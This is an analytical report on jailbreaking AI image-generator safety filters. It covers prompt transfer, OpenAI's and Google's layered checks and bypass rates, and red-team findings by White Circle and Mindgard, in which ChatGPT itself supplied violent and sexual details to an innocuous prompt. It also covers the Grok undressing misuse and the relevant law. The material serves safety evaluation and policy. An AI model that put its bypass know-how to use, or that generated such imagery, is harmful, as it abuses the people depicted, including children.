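OECD's *Researchers Bypass AI Image Generator Safeguards to Create NSFW Content* (2023) describes an early related case in which a team at Johns Hopkins University used adversarial prompts to get past the safety filters of both Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL-E 2. The case does not by itself establish that a prompt made on one system also worked on the other.

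### What helps and hinders transfer

A prompt can transfer when two models respond to a change of wording in similar ways. In the film-review example, replacing "superb" with "decent" changed the embedding by $(-0.4,0.1)$ and lowered the score by 0.9. Suppose a second classifier uses the same embeddings but has different weights, $w'$. The replacement changes its score by

$$\Delta s'=w'\cdot(-0.4,\,0.1)$$

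If $w'=(1.5,-1)$, the score falls by 0.7, so most of the effect carries over. If $w'=(0.5,2)$, the score does not change. Models that learned from similar data are more likely to resemble the first case.

Transfer is even easier when two systems share a component, because the attacker then has part of the target. CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* lists CLIP ViT-L/14 as the checker's parent model. Stable Diffusion therefore uses CLIP's text encoder to process the prompt and CLIP's image encoder to check the picture, and anyone can download both.

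Commercial services share some components too. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, fewer than five commercially available classifiers can recognise previously unknown child abuse images, and most platforms that disclose their supplier use one from Thorn, a child-protection organisation, or one from Google. A weakness in either classifier could affect many services at once, but an outsider without the classifier's weights could not use gradients to find it.

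Laboratory attacks are less likely to work on commercial services because the text encoders of recent generators have little in common with CLIP, and some services no longer use a diffusion model. OpenAI (2025) described the image generation in GPT-4o as autoregressive, meaning it builds a picture piece by piece, much as a language model generates text.

Many services have a language model interpret or expand the request before the generator draws the image. An odd string that worked on an open model may not work after this step. The attacker also can't compute the gradient of an unknown filter. An image checker checks the finished picture, regardless of how the request was worded. An operator can suspend an account that keeps submitting suspicious requests, which limits how many prompts an attacker can try.

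### Safeguards in ChatGPT and Gemini

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes checks at several points. Classifiers screen each request and block those that break OpenAI's rules. A larger model, which handles both text and pictures and reasons about the rules, then checks everything that goes into the generator, including the user's photographs. The same model checks the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5System Card*, published in September, describes a language model that makes the first check.

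OpenAI also reviews conversations afterwards for signs of biological misuse and suspends some accounts when it finds a continuing pattern. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* describes similar monitoring for attempts to sexualise children. The company compares images with databases of known abuse material and runs Thorn's classifier on uploads to detect new material. It also adds metadata and an invisible watermark to the pictures it generates, which help people identify them as AI-made but don't prevent anyone from generating them.

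*Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), Google DeepMind's model card for the generator known as Nano Banana 2, reports that the company filtered the training data, trained the model further on human feedback and added safety filters to the finished product. Specialist teams tried to make the model break its rules, and evaluators from outside the development team assessed it separately. The card gives no success rates for these tests.

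OpenAI's checks are much more capable than the word lists and small classifiers that many published attacks targeted. In Jin and colleagues' benchmark, a filter based on GPT-4o-mini caught nearly all the gradient-made prompts, though nobody had adapted those prompts to that filter. Ball and colleagues' theorem covers only filters that run much faster than the model they protect, so it applies less clearly when the filter is a large reasoning model.

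### What OpenAI's own tests measured

To test Images 2.0, OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. It generated the pictures and measured whether each layer of checks would have caught the harmful ones. An automated grader decided which pictures were harmful by consensus of ten judgements. OpenAI also tested the "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons and searches the web before drawing, and ran the prompts more than once to collect enough harmful pictures.

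| Result | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Harmful pictures | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Harmful pictures caught by the prompt layer | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Harmful pictures caught by the image layer | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Harmful pictures missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

These figures show how much a text filter adds to a commercial system, which the benchmark by Jin and colleagues did not measure. In standard mode, the image layer alone would have missed 87 harmful pictures. The prompt layer caught 60 of these, which reduced by 69% the number that would have reached a user. In thinking mode, it reduced the number by 46%, from 107 to 58.

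The two layers also made largely separate mistakes. If their errors were unrelated, the expected number of harmful pictures missed by both in standard mode would be

$$685\times\frac{156}{685}\times\frac{87}{685}\approx 20$$

where 156 is the number that the prompt layer missed. The actual number was 27. In thinking mode, the expected number was 56 and the actual number 58. A prompt that got past the text check was therefore only slightly more likely than others to produce a picture that the image check missed. This might not hold for prompts that an attacker had optimised against both layers together.

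The layers caught a smaller share of harmful pictures in thinking mode. OpenAI trained that mode to turn harmful requests into safe pictures, so the harmful pictures that remained came from prompts on which this training had failed, and these were probably harder to catch. Harmful pictures got through at nearly the same rate in both modes, in 0.87% of standard generations and 0.84% of thinking ones.

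OpenAI has published similar tests of its later generators. *"تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها*, a 2026 article on the news site Arab 48, reports the results for Images 2.6, which OpenAI released on 4 November. Each generator has a more detailed version, Sunburst, and a faster one, Flare.

| Date of test | Generator | Harmful picture not blocked |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Images 2.0, standard mode | 0.87% |
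| September 2026 | Images 2.0 | 1.64% |
| September 2026 | Images 2.5 Sunburst | 1.09% |
| September 2026 | Images 2.5 Flare | 1.41% |
| November 2026 | Images 2.6 Sunburst | 1.72% |
| November 2026 | Images 2.6 Flare | 2.14% |

Images 2.0 has two different rates because the tests differed, so the table does not show that the safeguards became weaker. None of the differences in these rates within the September test was statistically significant. Arab 48 reports that OpenAI also found no significant overall difference between Images 2.5 and 2.6 when it tested them on the same 3,077 prompts. Images 2.6 can also make short animations, and OpenAI acknowledges that violations arising from movement, rather than from any single frame, remain hard to detect.

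The rates for individual subjects depend on very few cases. In the September test, the percentages for sexual content are consistent with a set of 193 prompts, for which Sunburst produced one harmful picture that was not blocked, Flare two and Images 2.0 four.

With Sunburst, OpenAI's safeguards blocked 21.9% of the test prompts and missed 1.09%, or about 20 blocked for every one missed. For sexual content the ratio was about 170 to 1. An attacker who works by trial and error therefore leaves a long record of blocked requests, which the operator can use to suspend the account. Attacks that transfer would be most useful here, because a prompt perfected on an open model needs fewer attempts on the service.

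Every prompt in the tests was meant to produce harmful pictures, so these rates do not estimate how often ordinary use produces them. But even a low rate can matter at the scale of a commercial service. CIOL's *OpenAI Images 2.6 Brings GIF Creation and 50% Faster Generation* (2026) reports that people make about 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's services. If one in 100,000 of those came from a prompt like those in the November test, about 690 to 860 harmful pictures would get through each week.

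The tests have two larger gaps. The April and September cards give no false positive rate, so readers can't tell how often the protection blocks harmless requests. The tests also used a fixed set of prompts, whereas an attacker can keep changing a prompt until it works.

### White Circle's tests

White Circle, an AI security company, tested OpenAI's and Google's generators in 2026 with an automated method that needed no access to their weights. Its first results covered DALL·E 3, GPT-Image-2 (the model behind Images 2.0) and Nano Banana 2, and it later added newer models. EURweb gives these success rates for producing forbidden nudity:

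| Company | Earlier model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Nano Banana 2: 9.5% | Nano Banana 2.1: 20.7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-Image-2: 3.3% | GPT-Image-2.5-Flare: 7.8% |

DALL·E 3, an older OpenAI model, had a rate of 13.3%. In the tests by Cheng and colleagues, its web version refused more than half of the harmless borderline requests. If the two versions use similar filters, frequent refusals of harmless requests did not make the model especially hard to attack.

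White Circle's results appear to contradict OpenAI's own test, in which Flare was no worse than Images 2.0. White Circle's rate for Flare was 7.8% of attempts, while OpenAI's was 1.04% of sexual prompts. The gap is partly due to White Circle's counting rule. It counted an attempt as successful if at least one of three pictures broke the nudity rules, so between 2.6% and 7.8% of individual pictures did. But White Circle used the same rule for Images 2.0, so the rule cannot explain why its rate for Flare was more than double the older model's.

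A more likely explanation is that OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts while White Circle searched for new ones. A newer generator can do as well as an older one on fixed prompts and still have more weaknesses for a search to find. White Circle also used OpenAI's public programming interface, which may not apply the same checks as the system OpenAI evaluated. The comparison could also be unfair to the newer generation, because Flare is its faster version and EURweb gives no rate for Sunburst.

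Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* reports two possible explanations from White Circle. More capable models may be better at following unusual instructions, or developers may have put more effort into new abilities than into safeguards. White Circle has not established either explanation. Neither OpenAI nor Google initially answered the technology site Ars Technica's questions about the results.

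The tests needed little special equipment. According to Infobae, White Circle used freely available models, including a version of Alibaba's Qwen, to write the prompts and judge the pictures. Its founder, Denis Shilov, argues that governments should require independent testing because AI companies grade their own safety. Dmitrii Kharlapenko, an engineer at the company, says the field has no agreed minimum standard for measuring such weaknesses. White Circle sells security services, so it benefits from demand for testing, but the conflict between its results and OpenAI's is a good reason for a third party to run both tests on the same models.

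### Mindgard's finding

An attack on a commercial service can be much simpler than White Circle's. In June 2026, the BBC reported that Mindgard, a British AI security company, had made ChatGPT produce graphic violence and sexualised images with an innocent-looking prompt that did not specify any subject. ChatGPT, then using the language model GPT-5.4, supplied the violent and sexual details itself.

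Nairametrics' *Researchers discover ChatGPT can be tricked into generating sexualised, violent images* (2026) reports that Mindgard told OpenAI about the problem in May and received an automated reply. OpenAI tried to block the prompt, but Mindgard easily got around the fix. After the BBC contacted OpenAI, it added further safeguards and said it combines automated systems with human review to block harmful material. Mindgard found that more small changes to the prompt still produced disturbing pictures.

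A filter for forbidden requests had little to detect in this prompt, because the user had asked for nothing forbidden. If ChatGPT was using the safeguards described in April's system card, the check on the finished pictures must also have failed. The unsuccessful repairs suggest that OpenAI blocked wording close to the original prompt without correcting the underlying behaviour.

Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported in July that Mindgard had used the same prompt on a competing service, SpaceXAI's chatbot Grok, with similar results. This is evidence that a readable prompt can transfer between commercial services whose models and filters come from different companies, but it provides no evidence about whether prompts made with gradients transfer.

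### Harm that depends on culture

Some harmful pictures look ordinary to most people because a gesture or symbol can be meaningless in one country and a grave insult in another. *CuRSE-Bench* collects 10,709 prompts for everyday scenes that carry a harmful meaning in one of six regions, such as East Asia or Europe. At least two independent sources document each meaning, and at least one native speaker from the region confirmed that each selected prompt was harmful there. Another 2,648 prompts are harmful in any culture and serve as a comparison.

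The same language model rated each prompt for harm from 0 to 10, with and without instructions to judge as an expert on the region. The instructions raised the average score from 6.92 to 7.74 on the culture-specific prompts but lowered it by 0.02 on the comparison prompts. They had therefore not simply made the model stricter.

The effect also depended on giving the model information about the right region. East Asian prompts scored an average of 7.67 with information about East Asia, 7.45 with no regional information and 7.16 with information about Europe. Model size mattered too. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored the East Asian prompts almost the same with and without regional instructions, while the 32-billion-parameter version showed a clear difference. A small prompt filter may therefore miss region-specific meanings even when its operator tells it which region to consider.

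Of a subset of the culture-specific prompts, 96.3% passed both the text and the image filters that came with five image generators. Published attacks designed to evade such filters passed between 0.6% and 55.2% of the time. The culture-specific prompts needed no optimisation because they contained nothing the filters checked for. The 96.3% is a bypass rate and does not measure how many of the pictures were harmful. A separate set of moderation models blocked 78% of the prompts about privacy, where the wording often gave some clue, but only 37% of those about religion.

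None of these tests covered the complete safety systems of ChatGPT or Gemini. However, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, used as judges, also gave the East Asian prompts higher harm ratings when the judges had regional instructions, by 0.58 and 0.82 points respectively. OpenAI's and Google's models may therefore recognise some harmful meanings only when directed to the relevant culture.

The benchmark uses only English prompts, omits Africa and Oceania, and groups many different cultures into each region. If a service corrected the blind spot by blocking these scenes everywhere, it would refuse many harmless requests, because most of the scenes are offensive in only one place.

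### Misuse that needs no gradients

White Circle's and Mindgard's results support the view that gradient-based attacks are a minor part of the problem. The most prominent case of real misuse required even less skill. In the weeks around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok to undress people in photographs. The Decoder's *Grok's image editing tool generated sexualized images of children* reports that a simple text command was enough, and that Grok's developer, then called xAI, admitted "lapses in safeguards". The Decoder's *Elon Musk’s xAI finally blocks nude image generation following pressure from regulators* cites an estimate by deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh that Grok was producing around 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour.

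404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* describes a new filter on Civitai, a site for making and sharing AI images, introduced after an investigation into sexual images of real people made without their consent. When 404 Media tested the filter, it blocked a plain request for nudity. A basic safeguard can therefore stop the easiest misuse, even if a determined attacker could get around it.

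Most people who make nude images with AI are probably not determined attackers. Infobae describes a survey of internet users in the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom, which Google published in July 2026. Of those who admitted making such images, 20% said they had done it for fun or as a joke, and about a third said they were experimenting with the technology. The survey's report concluded that safeguards could deter some of this abuse.

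Counts of AI-generated child abuse images are also rising. Watson reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, identified 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 that were illegal under British law, about 40% more than in the whole of 2025. As reported, the count does not separate images made with commercial services from those made with open models, which can be run without a filter. It is therefore unclear how many of the images involved defeating a filter. The foundation wants developers to build safeguards into the generators themselves and test new models thoroughly before release.

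Researchers who study gradient-based attacks can reply that developers should test filters against skilled attackers even if most attackers try simpler methods first. Developers can use gradients to find and correct a weakness before release, whereas OpenAI had to repair the one Mindgard found after the service was already in use.

One skilled attacker can also help many unskilled ones. *Google and OpenAI chatbots strip women in photos to bikinis* (Drecksler, 2025) describes a Reddit forum where users exchanged advice on getting round the safeguards of Google's and OpenAI's chatbots, until Reddit banned it. If a prompt made with gradients works on a commercial service, people who could not have produced it themselves can copy it.

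This reply justifies including gradient-based tests but not relying on them alone, because readable prompts have defeated some complete systems more often than gradient-based attacks have. The highest success rate in any test is only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve.

### What the law requires of providers

Existing laws mostly concern harmful images and how a company responds to them. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, the media regulator Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its global revenue, whichever is greater. In January 2026, Ofcom began investigating X over Grok's images. The same month, *Elon Musk's Grok appears to modify image generation after outcry* (Gold, 2026) reported that California's attorney general had begun an investigation and that Indonesia and Malaysia had banned Grok.

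In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of real people without their consent, including images made with AI. It also requires platforms that carry users' posts to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. A separate law requires online services to report apparent child abuse material they become aware of. In January 2026 the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue the people who made the images, but the House of Representatives still had to approve it.

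None of these American or British measures sets a maximum attack success rate for an image generator's filter. A provider with a weak filter can still meet the duty to remove an image after a complaint, but the image may already have spread by then.

Model suppliers also pass some responsibility to their customers. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* requires developers who build products on the company's models to ensure that their users comply with the law. Those developers can add their own filters, but they cannot inspect OpenAI's weights to find out which prompts its safeguards miss.
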